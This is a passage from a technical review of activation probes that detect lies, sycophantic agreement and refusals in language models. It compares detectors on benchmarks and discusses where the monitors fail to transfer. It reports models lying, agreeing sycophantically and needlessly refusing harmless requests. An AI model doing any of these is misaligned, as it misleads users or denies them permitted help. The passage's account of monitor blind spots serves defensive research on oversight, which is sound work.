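The researchers designed the new roles and the knowledge direction after seeing the original contrast fail on the knowledge reports, so those results are not a blind test. A fairer test uses 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama that the UK AI Security Institute released separately. The extended contrast scored 0.977 and the instruction-trained probe 0.971, which the researchers treat as a tie. This collection is also easy, since the median contrast between random roles scored 0.804 on it and the 97.5th percentile was 0.955.

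On two models, the extended contrast catches a larger average share of lies than the trained probe when false alarms are limited to 1% of a dataset's honest answers. The table gives this share for each detector.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 32% | 13% | 28% | 2% |
| Original contrast | 34% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Extended contrast | 47% | 14% | 43% | 2% |
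| Knowledge direction | 21% | 21% | 7% | 2% |

Even the best result misses more than half of the lies. These thresholds also require honest answers from the same dataset, which may not be available when monitoring for a new kind of lie. The extended contrast caught 41% of Llama's lies and flagged 3% of the honest answers when the threshold was set on ordinary requests instead. On the knowledge reports, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.500, which is chance.

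The trained probe did better in the most independent test, Cadenza Labs' competition *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), which EleutherAI had entered. The test data came from fine-tuned models and from models prompted to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* used a procedure fixed before any of the test data was read, and scored the eight of ten datasets whose models it could access.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Rank among 30 entries |
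|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry | 0.868 | 1 |
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.784 | 5 |
| Extended contrast | 0.705 | 11 |
| Extended contrast plus knowledge direction | 0.657 | 16 |

The trained probe beat the extended contrast on six of the eight datasets. One of its largest leads was on invented citations, where it scored 0.862 and the contrast scored 0.683. These scores leave out the reasoning that some models write before they answer. With the reasoning included, the extended contrast rose to 0.799. The trained probe scored 0.784, but on replies without reasoning, so these two scores can't establish which method is better.

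EleutherAI also trained more than ten linear probes for the competition, mostly as differences of means between labelled lies and honest replies. They often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on new datasets. The team later retested five, and each ranked lies significantly below honest replies on at least one dataset. A difference of means can therefore fail to transfer even though it involves no fitting.

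### What the roles add

The main comparison in *The Geometry of Lies* is between a difference of means from role-played replies and logistic regression on labelled lies, so either the method or the examples could explain the gap. Training logistic regression on the role-played replies would separate these explanations. Mahadik and Skapars mainly compare two logistic regressions trained on the same labelled replies, which tests the restriction to persona coordinates but not the contrast itself. Existing evidence points mostly to the examples. EleutherAI's differences of means failed when computed from ordinary labelled lies, and on Llama, trained probes nearly matched the extended contrast once their training data was more varied or more realistic.

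A persona contrast provides varied examples without anyone having to find lies. This is useful when a model's lies are rare or hard to verify, but it requires generating a few thousand replies and grading them with a second model. The advantage is small if someone has already labelled several kinds of lie.

Part of the contrast's signal is present before the model starts its reply. On Llama, the extended contrast averages 0.899 over the five datasets when it scores the whole reply, and 0.825 when it scores only the last token before the reply. That token can carry information about the prompt or about what the model is about to do, but not about the wording of a lie. The direction therefore picks up more than wording, though much of the rest may come from the situation the prompt sets up.

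Steering gives some evidence that the contrast also captures the characters' style. In 27 scenarios from AI Liar, Llama had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Steering along the extended contrast reduced how often it disclosed the fact from 48% to 20%, and the original contrast had the same effect. Steering along the instruction-trained probe's direction reduced disclosure only to 39%, a change within sampling error. The steered answers took on the style of the deceptive roles, which may explain the drop in disclosure. These results come from one answer per scenario, graded by a single AI reader.

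The dependence on wording is clearest in an attempt to improve the contrast. Expanding the 30 questions to 150, to cover more topics and kinds of manipulation, lowered the average over the five datasets from 0.899 to 0.881 and the score on the knowledge reports by 0.134. Most of that drop came from questions to which an honest role truthfully replies "I don't know", which put denials into the honest average as well. But on identical replies, the score rose from 0.721 to 0.739. Anyone building a persona contrast should therefore count how often each group of roles uses the phrases that matter in deployment, and balance those counts even if the benchmark average gets worse.

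## Sycophancy: why directions for lying often miss it

A sycophantic reply can match an honest one word for word. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic if the model would have given a different answer to a user who had no opinion, and sincere otherwise. In one of the broadest tests, directions for truth or lying scored close to chance on sycophancy, even though a sycophantic reply asserts something the model has reason to think false. Researchers disagree about whether the low scores come from using trained probes, so that a difference of means would do better.

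### How agreement can pass for sycophancy

When a user states a view on a factual question, the reply falls into one of four groups.

| Reply | User's claim | Model agrees | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | False | Yes | False |
| Genuine agreement | True | Yes | True |
| Correct disagreement | False | No | True |
| Incorrect disagreement | True | No | False |

Any two of the last three columns determine the third, which limits the alternative explanations a set of examples can rule out. If every negative example is a correct disagreement, a direction can separate the classes perfectly by detecting agreement. Using only genuine agreements as negatives removes that shortcut, but a direction can still separate the classes by detecting that the user's claim is false, regardless of the reply.

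As with Bajwa and Poesio's data, a detector that responds only to agreement scores well when few of the negatives are genuine agreements. If these make up a share $g$ of the negatives,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1-\frac{g}{2}$$

The detector scores 1.00 when none of the negatives are genuine agreement, 0.95 when 10% are, and 0.50 when all are. It would be nearly useless in practice, because models mostly agree with claims that are true. If 50 of 1,000 agreements are sycophantic, the detector also flags the other 950.

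Sorting replies into the four groups also requires knowing what the model believes. Vennemeyer and colleagues check this with neutral prompts, on which the model must assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up and give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps multiple-choice questions that the model still answers correctly after the options swap places, then counts how many it gets wrong when the user states a wrong opinion.

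Without checks like these, researchers can mistake random changes in answers for sycophancy. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first labelled replies as sycophantic whenever the answer changed to match the user's view. They concluded that many of these changes were probably random, because adding an opinion also moved some answers away from it.

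### What the activations keep apart

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. Each direction is the average activation for replies that showed the behaviour minus the average for all other replies. They read the activation at the very end of the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, reading it two tokens earlier lowered the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.62.

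In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement scored about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The errors in Llama-3.3-70B explain the weak scores in early layers. In layers 5 to 20, the directions confused agreement with disagreement in only 80 of 40,000 replies, but they assigned just 53% of the agreements to the right kind, which is little better than guessing. In layers 65 to 80, they assigned 93% correctly.

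A sycophancy detector that reads an early layer therefore mostly detects agreement. It could still score well, because only a third of the negatives in the Llama data are genuine agreements. A detector that responded only to agreement would score 0.83 on that data.

The angle between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement changes with depth in the same way. In Qwen3-30B, their cosine is about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, falls to 0.07 by layer 25, and then rises somewhat. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models and conclude that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations.

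A simpler explanation also fits these results. Suppose each activation shifts by $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ along one axis, depending on whether the model agrees, and by $+\tau$ or $-\tau$ along a perpendicular axis, depending on whether the user's claim is false. With four groups of equal size, the difference of means is proportional to $(\alpha, \tau)$ for sycophantic agreement and $(\alpha, -\tau)$ for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is

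$$\frac{\alpha^2-\tau^2}{\alpha^2+\tau^2}$$

In early layers, where the model represents agreement but not yet much about truth, $\tau$ is small and the cosine is close to 1. For the cosine to fall to 0.07, $\tau$ only has to grow to $0.93\alpha$. The direction $(\alpha, \tau)$ also ranks sycophantic replies above all three other groups. A model that represents agreement and truth separately can therefore produce nearly perpendicular directions and near-perfect detection without any further representation of sycophancy. The two signals are enough for detection as long as both carry over to new data.

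Praise is easier to separate. Its direction works well from about layer 8 and has a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer, so a monitor for sycophantic agreement is likely to miss flattery. Differences of this kind may contribute to the two clusters of sycophancy datasets in the persona experiments. To stop the praise direction from relying on particular words, Vennemeyer and colleagues included near misses such as "perfectly adequate", which isn't praise, and "terribly effective", which is. They didn't try to distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, because there is no answer key for that. Instead, they had the user claim to be a professor, so that calling the user "brilliant" for working out 18 − 12 would be excessive.

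Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model to test whether it uses the directions separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0 point.

This result is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears. After the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement in general would therefore also have raised sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement at its maximum. Steering against genuine agreement has the reverse problem, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could barely fall.

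A test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, avoids this problem. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with the user's misinformation and 6.2% correctly agreed with true claims. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 percentage points and correct agreement by 0.1. Subtracting it lowered them by 4.5 and 0.2 points. Steering was therefore selective on harder questions too, but its effects were small.

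### From factual truth to sycophantic lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether probes for five kinds of truth also detect sycophantic lies. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false statements for each of four kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). For the fifth kind, ethical truth, they used 4,000 short examples from an existing set of ethical judgements.

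They built the sycophancy dataset in three steps.

1. Ask Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, and record its answers.
2. Ask again after adding a short biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who states an answer. If the model abandons its own answer for the user's, count the reply as a lie.
3. Pair each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography. In this version, the user states the answer that the model already believed, and the model gives it.

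The model agrees with the user in both members of a pair, so a detector that picked up only agreement would score 0.50. The model also wrote the replies itself. Only 8.5% of them were sycophantic, and the rate was lower still when the model had been confident in its first answer.

Before running the main tests, Ying and colleagues compared logistic regression, a difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. They trained each on the last token, on the average of the tokens or on every token separately. They chose logistic regression on averaged tokens for the main tests because it transferred well between kinds of truth. The comparison covered only the truth datasets, so it doesn't show which method transfers best to sycophancy. It also favoured logistic regression, because they had already used that method to narrow the choice to five layers.

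A probe trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, and a probe trained on sycophancy scored only 0.60 on definitional truth. Probes trained and tested on sycophancy scored above 0.95, so the activations do contain the information needed to detect it.

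Truth probes failed on one other dataset, in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies here because the user expects false ones, so that failure depends partly on how lying is defined. The sycophancy result doesn't have this problem, since a sycophantic reply contradicts what the model said before.

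The reply format may still contribute to the poor transfer. The truth probes were trained mostly on complete factual sentences, whereas a sycophantic lie is a single letter in "I believe the best answer is (D)". Averaging over the reply dilutes whatever signal that letter carries. Testing the same probes on wrong letters given to a user who stated no opinion would separate the effect of format from that of sycophancy.

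More flexible detectors have a similar problem. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of their lie categories for training. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those categories but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out ones. Training on sycophancy transferred reasonably well to other forms of sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that a detector trained this way learns patterns of agreement.

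### What training on everything together recovers

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it roughly matched the best single-dataset probe on each dataset, including sycophancy. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on one kind of data often fail to find it.

A general direction in this sense needn't correspond to any feature that the kinds of lie share. Suppose factual lies differ from true statements by 4 standard deviations along one axis, and sycophantic lies differ from honest replies by 4 along a perpendicular axis. A probe trained on either kind scores 0.998 on that kind and 0.50 on the other, but the direction halfway between the axes scores 0.98 on both.

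That direction would do no better than chance on a third kind of lie with its own axis. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, and warn that even a broadly trained detector could miss new kinds of deception. It is therefore better to include sycophantic lies and genuine agreements in the training data than to expect a factual probe to cover them.

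### Why a covariance-weighted cosine predicts transfer

The plain cosine between two probes turned out to be a mediocre guide to transfer. For most pairs of datasets it was near zero, whether or not the probes transferred. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version weighted by the covariance of the test data, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

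Here $w_A$ is the direction under test, $w_B$ is a direction trained on the same kind of data as the test set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations, with both classes pooled. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test examples, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

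The plain cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, even those in which the activations hardly vary. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. If two probes have directions (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the test data has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second, their plain cosine is −0.98, as if they were nearly opposites. Their weighted cosine is +0.98, because the second coordinate barely affects either probe's scores and the two rank examples almost identically.

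Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. In simulations with five types of data distribution, the weighted cosine's $R^2$ was always above 0.95, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

This close fit is expected because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The probe $w_B$ separates its own kind of data almost perfectly, so correlating with its scores is nearly the same as correlating with the labels. A probe whose scores correlate with the labels must also rank the examples fairly well. For two equal classes with normally distributed scores, correlations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 with the label give AUROCs of 0.56, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie almost on a straight line.

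The measure helps explain a transfer result but is of little use for predicting one, because computing it requires $w_B$, and therefore labelled examples of the new kind of lie. With those examples, one can measure the AUROC directly.

### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues repeated the test on base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, and found that truth probes transferred better to sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.59 in the smaller chat model and 0.62 in the larger one. The probes' directions were also further apart in the chat versions, so the change is visible without the weighted cosine.

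Ying and colleagues suggest that this change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The experiment doesn't test this, because further training changes many things at once, any of which could affect behaviour. Even a detector with the base models' 0.74 would perform poorly.

The result for two Qwen models also depended on how Ying and colleagues trained the probes. The difference between base and chat versions appeared with a regularization strength of 1, but not with the $10^{-4}$ they used in the main experiments. Since a stronger penalty brings the logistic regression direction closer to the difference of means, a difference-of-means direction might give another result.

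### Shared attention heads

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share much more than such transfer scores suggest. Pandey measured how much the output of each attention head (one of the components that make up a layer's attention term) changed between two versions of a prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, the user gives a wrong or a correct answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. The two tasks used different trivia questions.

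In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads that responded most to one task were also among the top 15 for the other. About one would be shared by chance. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads detect when the user is wrong, and that the model may agree anyway.

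Agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, involved many of the same heads as factual error, but the directions for the two were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. A detector built from factual errors would therefore probably miss agreement about opinions.

Pandey's results conflict less with those of Ying and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies label different things. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates prompts in which the user is wrong from prompts in which the user is right. Pandey reads it at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, so it can't show whether the model goes on to agree with the user or correct them. Ying and colleagues score the reply itself, after the model has given in.

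In one of Pandey's experiments, training Mistral-7B to resist wrong opinions cut its sycophancy rate from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements almost as well after this training (AUROC 0.836) as before it (0.844). The signal for errors remained after the model had mostly stopped agreeing with them. This supports Pandey's account, but it also means that a monitor can't treat the signal alone as evidence of sycophancy. The monitor would have to check whether the reply agrees with the user's error as well.

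### Do trained probes hide the shared part?

To reconcile the findings, Pandey argues that trained probes overfit to details of each task, while a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. As evidence, Pandey reports that trained probes for sycophancy and lying have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the difference-of-means directions have similarities of 0.44 to 0.73. The table lists these values alongside Pandey's transfer results for the same models.

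| Model | Cosine between differences of means | 95th percentile with shuffled labels | AUROC, sycophancy prompts to false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.38 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 | not reported |

All six cosines exceed what shuffled labels usually produce, so the directions have something in common, though the margin for Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.06. Among the three models with both measurements, transfer is worst in the model with the highest cosine and best in the model with the lowest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to treat a high cosine as proof of good transfer.

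A trained probe can put weight on coordinates that hardly vary, which lowers its plain cosine with other probes without affecting how it ranks examples. The low cosine between trained probes is therefore not evidence of overfitting. Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosines even between probes that transferred almost perfectly.

In the main text, Pandey attributes the transfer score of 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B, shown in the last column, to "mean-difference probes on the shared subspace", but the appendix on the experiment describes a logistic regression with L2 regularization, trained on the full activations of 200 prompts. The result therefore shows that a trained probe can transfer well between these two tasks. It can't show an advantage for the difference of means, because Pandey gives no AUROC for that method. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that trained probes fail because they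 overfit.

A difference of means also includes task-specific properties that correlate with the label, as it did with formality in the two-dimensional example, so it doesn't isolate what the tasks share. The shared part may not be recognition of error either. In both of Pandey's tasks, one class contains wrong trivia answers, which are probably less likely text than correct ones. If both directions responded to unlikely text, they would also have a high cosine.

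### An experiment that would settle the question

No study so far has compared trained linear probes with difference-of-means directions on how well they transfer from factual truth to sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two on sycophancy, but trained both on sycophantic replies.

1. Fit logistic regression and a difference of means to the same activations from true and false statements. Include a difference of means on standardized activations, so that scaling can't explain the result, and choose the layer for each method using factual data alone.
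2. Collect the model's own replies to questions it demonstrably knows, in all four groups of the table at the start of this section. Use both full sentences and multiple-choice letters. Incorrect disagreements will be scarce, so some may have to come from prompting.
3. Score both directions on sycophantic against genuine agreement, then on sycophantic agreement against correct disagreement. Resample the same examples for both methods to get an interval for the difference in AUROC.
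4. Repeat with larger training sets and stronger penalties, and then with training and test data exchanged.

If Pandey is right, the difference of means should transfer better in step 3, and logistic regression should catch up in step 4 as more data or a stronger penalty reduces overfitting. If the gap remains with plenty of data, overfitting isn't the cause, and the trained probe is more likely correcting for variation that takes a different form in sycophantic replies, as in the two-dimensional example where the nuisance variation changed direction. If both methods stay near 0.55, the training examples are the problem, and changing the method won't help.

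At the 8.5% rate Ying and colleagues observed, the test would need about 5,900 prompts to yield 500 sycophantic replies. With 500 genuine agreements as negatives, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.035. A sample this size could detect the large advantage Pandey's argument implies, but perhaps not differences as small as most in the head-to-head tests.

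## Refusal: separating it from harmfulness

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that tracks how harmful a request is will usually appear to predict refusal. Most published refusal directions come from data that doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal.

### How researchers build a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the usual method, a four-step difference of means, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

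1. Collect 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones.
2. Run each through the model and record the activations at every layer, at the template tokens that follow the instruction. The chat format adds these tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins.
3. For each layer and token, subtract the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones.
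4. Keep the one candidate that best controls refusal in steering tests on another 32 prompts per class.

In all 13 chat models they studied, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, intervening on the chosen direction changed whether the model refused.

The labels in step 1 describe the request rather than the reply, and step 4 selects the direction by how well it controls refusal rather than how well it predicts it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

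Later studies mostly kept this design. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard dataset, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead compares cases where the model refused with cases where it didn't. It reads the activations either at the template tokens or averaged over the reasoning the model writes before its reply. Averaging has a drawback for predicting refusal, because the model may already have written in its reasoning that it will refuse.

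### Four cases

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse or answer it, which gives four cases. The table shows three invented training sets of 200 prompts. Its last column gives the AUROC of a detector that responds only to harmfulness when it is used to detect refusal.

| Training set | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmfulness detector |
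|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Mostly typical | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a detector labels prompts as harmful or harmless without error, and we use those labels to predict refusal. If a share $a$ of the refused prompts and a share $b$ of the answered ones are harmful, its AUROC is $(1+a-b)/2$. When the test set contains only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers, the AUROC is 1, even though the detector measures only harmfulness and not whether the model will refuse.

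Both methods have the same ambiguity when trained on the two-case set. Suppose a request's harmfulness shifts an activation by +1 or −1 along one axis, the model's upcoming refusal or answer shifts it by +1 or −1 along a perpendicular axis, and the noise on each axis has variance 0.25. In the two-case set, the class averages differ by 2 on both axes, so the difference of means weights harmfulness and refusal equally. The trained direction is the same because harmfulness doesn't vary within either class.

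The other two cases, harmless requests that the model will refuse and harmful requests that it will answer, are therefore also the best test. A refusal detector should score the harmless requests higher, while a harmfulness detector will score the harmful ones higher. The next table gives the AUROC on such pairs, using the discriminant formula for the trained direction.

| Training set | Difference of means | Trained direction |
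|---|---|---|
| Two cases only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mostly typical | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Balanced | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With only 20 atypical prompts among 200, the trained direction weights harmfulness about a third as much as it weights refusal, while the difference-of-means direction weights it four fifths as much. A trained probe has this advantage whenever a correlated nuisance variable also varies within the classes.

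The difference of means can match it if we subtract the mean for answered prompts from the mean for refused prompts separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then average the two differences. Harmfulness cancels in each subtraction, whatever the group sizes. The result is less precise, because two of the four means here would come from only ten prompts each.

Refusal detectors can also be evaluated separately on harmful and harmless prompts. A detector that only distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.50 for refusal within each group, so the two scores show whether a detector predicts refusal beyond what harmfulness explains.

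### Two tokens, two signals

Zhao and colleagues used all four cases to find out where a model represents harmfulness and where it represents refusal. They compared two tokens, the last one of the user's instruction and the last one of the template that follows it. At each layer, they averaged the activations separately for harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. They then used cosine similarity to check which average was closer to the activations for the other two cases, harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused, the latter taken from XSTest.

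At the end of the instruction, a request's activations resembled the average for its own category, harmful or harmless, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. This held on average in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

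Individual requests fit the pattern less well. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests, from 100 examples per class. It compares the activation at the end of the instruction with the average for each class, then averages the result over layers. They tested it on the two atypical cases.

| Correctly classified by harmfulness | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
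| Harmless but refused | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered fell on the harmless side of the default threshold of zero. A tuned threshold might do better. But the model may not have represented some of these requests as harmful, in which case answering them was consistent with its representation.

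The directions also differ: in Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the template have a cosine similarity of around 0.1. Part of the difference may come from the tokens, since a template marker and the last word of a request can have quite different activations regardless of the request's content. Building both directions at the same token, from all four cases, would remove this possible cause.

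A steering test by Zhao and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, pushing Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction moved its answers towards "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, it should also have moved the answers towards "Certainly". It behaved more like a direction for the wording of refusals, in which "No" is a natural opening.

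A monitor that predicts refusal should therefore read the end of the template, and one that judges whether a request is harmful should read the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues used only class averages, so their results don't show whether a trained probe would separate harmfulness from refusal better at either position.

### What probes for harmful requests learn

A direction that does not track refusal may still fail to measure harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes trained to classify requests as malicious or benign. The probes were support vector machines, which maximise the margin between classes, applied to the last token at the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets.

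Accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two malicious collections recognised between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench requests as malicious, and at most 30.5% of those in HarmBench, another standard set. These figures use the threshold learned in training, so part of the failure could come from a shift in scores that still leaves malicious requests ranked above benign ones.

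Wang and colleagues therefore changed the content of requests while keeping their form. They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts with innocent ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". They then used it to reword the innocent versions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The table shows how often probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench flagged each version as malicious.

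| Harmless versions of AdvBench requests | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 75.6% | 79.4% | 73.6% |
| New phrasing | 17.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Both versions are harmless, so the difference comes from how the requests are phrased. Alarming words also trigger the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions like "How to kill a Python process". A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so the high scores there didn't require access to activations.

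The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99.0% on familiar data, but accuracy on the innocent rewrites fell to roughly 23% to 30%. Wang and colleagues did not test a difference of means, but that method would pick up the same phrasing.

None of these experiments measured refusal. The probes did about as well on base models as on chat models, on both familiar and new datasets, so they were probably not detecting a decision learned in safety training. The results still matter for refusal directions because many are computed from the same two datasets, AdvBench and Alpaca. The difference between the average activations on each may reflect phrasing as well as harmfulness and refusal.

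Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard misclassified at most 21.5% of the needlessly refused XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. Latent Guard uses averages over many layers and a different training set, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only on prompts that the model had refused. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the gap isn't evidence that averages work better than trained probes.

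### One direction or several

A detector built from one kind of refusal could miss others if the model represents them differently. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging activations to find directions that control refusal while leaving ordinary answers unchanged in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of such directions, in which any positive combination of several perpendicular vectors also controls refusal.

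Intervening on the difference of means lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a side effect that was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. This suggests that the difference of means contains something besides refusal. But this evidence is about controlling refusal, and it doesn't show that a monitor needs several directions to detect it. If two features both precede refusal, a monitor can detect it along a single direction by summing them.

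*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares difference-of-means directions for 11 categories of request. The categories include harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?" In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions for different categories are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain such low values, because directions from different samples of the same category have average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

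A cosine of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of a common refusal component than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the benign pool were equally far from a common centre, in three mutually perpendicular directions. The two categories would have nothing in common, but subtracting the same benign average from both would give their refusal directions a cosine of exactly 0.5.

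Steering hides these differences, because a stronger push along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts by similar amounts. The directions differed mostly in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, the directions from unsupported requests and from questions that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited the model's own limits. A steering test would therefore make the directions look nearly interchangeable, although they might predict quite different refusals.

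### Needless refusals and unfamiliar formats

A request that contains alarming text can be harmless because of what the user wants done with the text. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five kinds of task, including translation, sentiment analysis and deciphering, some of them with alarming content. For example, asking for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" is harmless, but the model may refuse. GPT-4o classified the replies, so the labels are based on how Llama behaved.

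They computed one difference-of-means direction for justified refusals and another for needless refusals, each relative to harmless requests that the model answered. At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.41. Needlessly refused requests lay near answered requests for the same task rather than near refused harmful requests, and the direction from answered to refused requests varied by task. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly groups separate, tasks scored 0.45, while refused and answered requests within a task scored only 0.17.

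Maskey and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes at each layer. Probes that identified the task were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% by layer 6, which is expected because each task has its own template. Probes that separated needless refusals from answers improved more gradually and did best in the middle layers. Needless refusals seemed easy to tell from justified ones, even at the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues warn that this may reflect differences in wording, because the two groups come from different datasets.

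These probes were trained and tested on the same five tasks. If the direction changes with the task, a detector trained on translation could fail on sentiment analysis, whichever method produced it. Training on four tasks and testing on the fifth would check this directly.

Emotional wording can also cause needless refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026) trains logistic regression on ordinary requests to separate refusals from answers at the last input token, then measures how emotional phrasing moves a request along the resulting direction. As a predictor of refusal should, the method uses labels based on the model's behaviour and makes its prediction before the reply begins, but it uses only a trained probe.

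### Other languages

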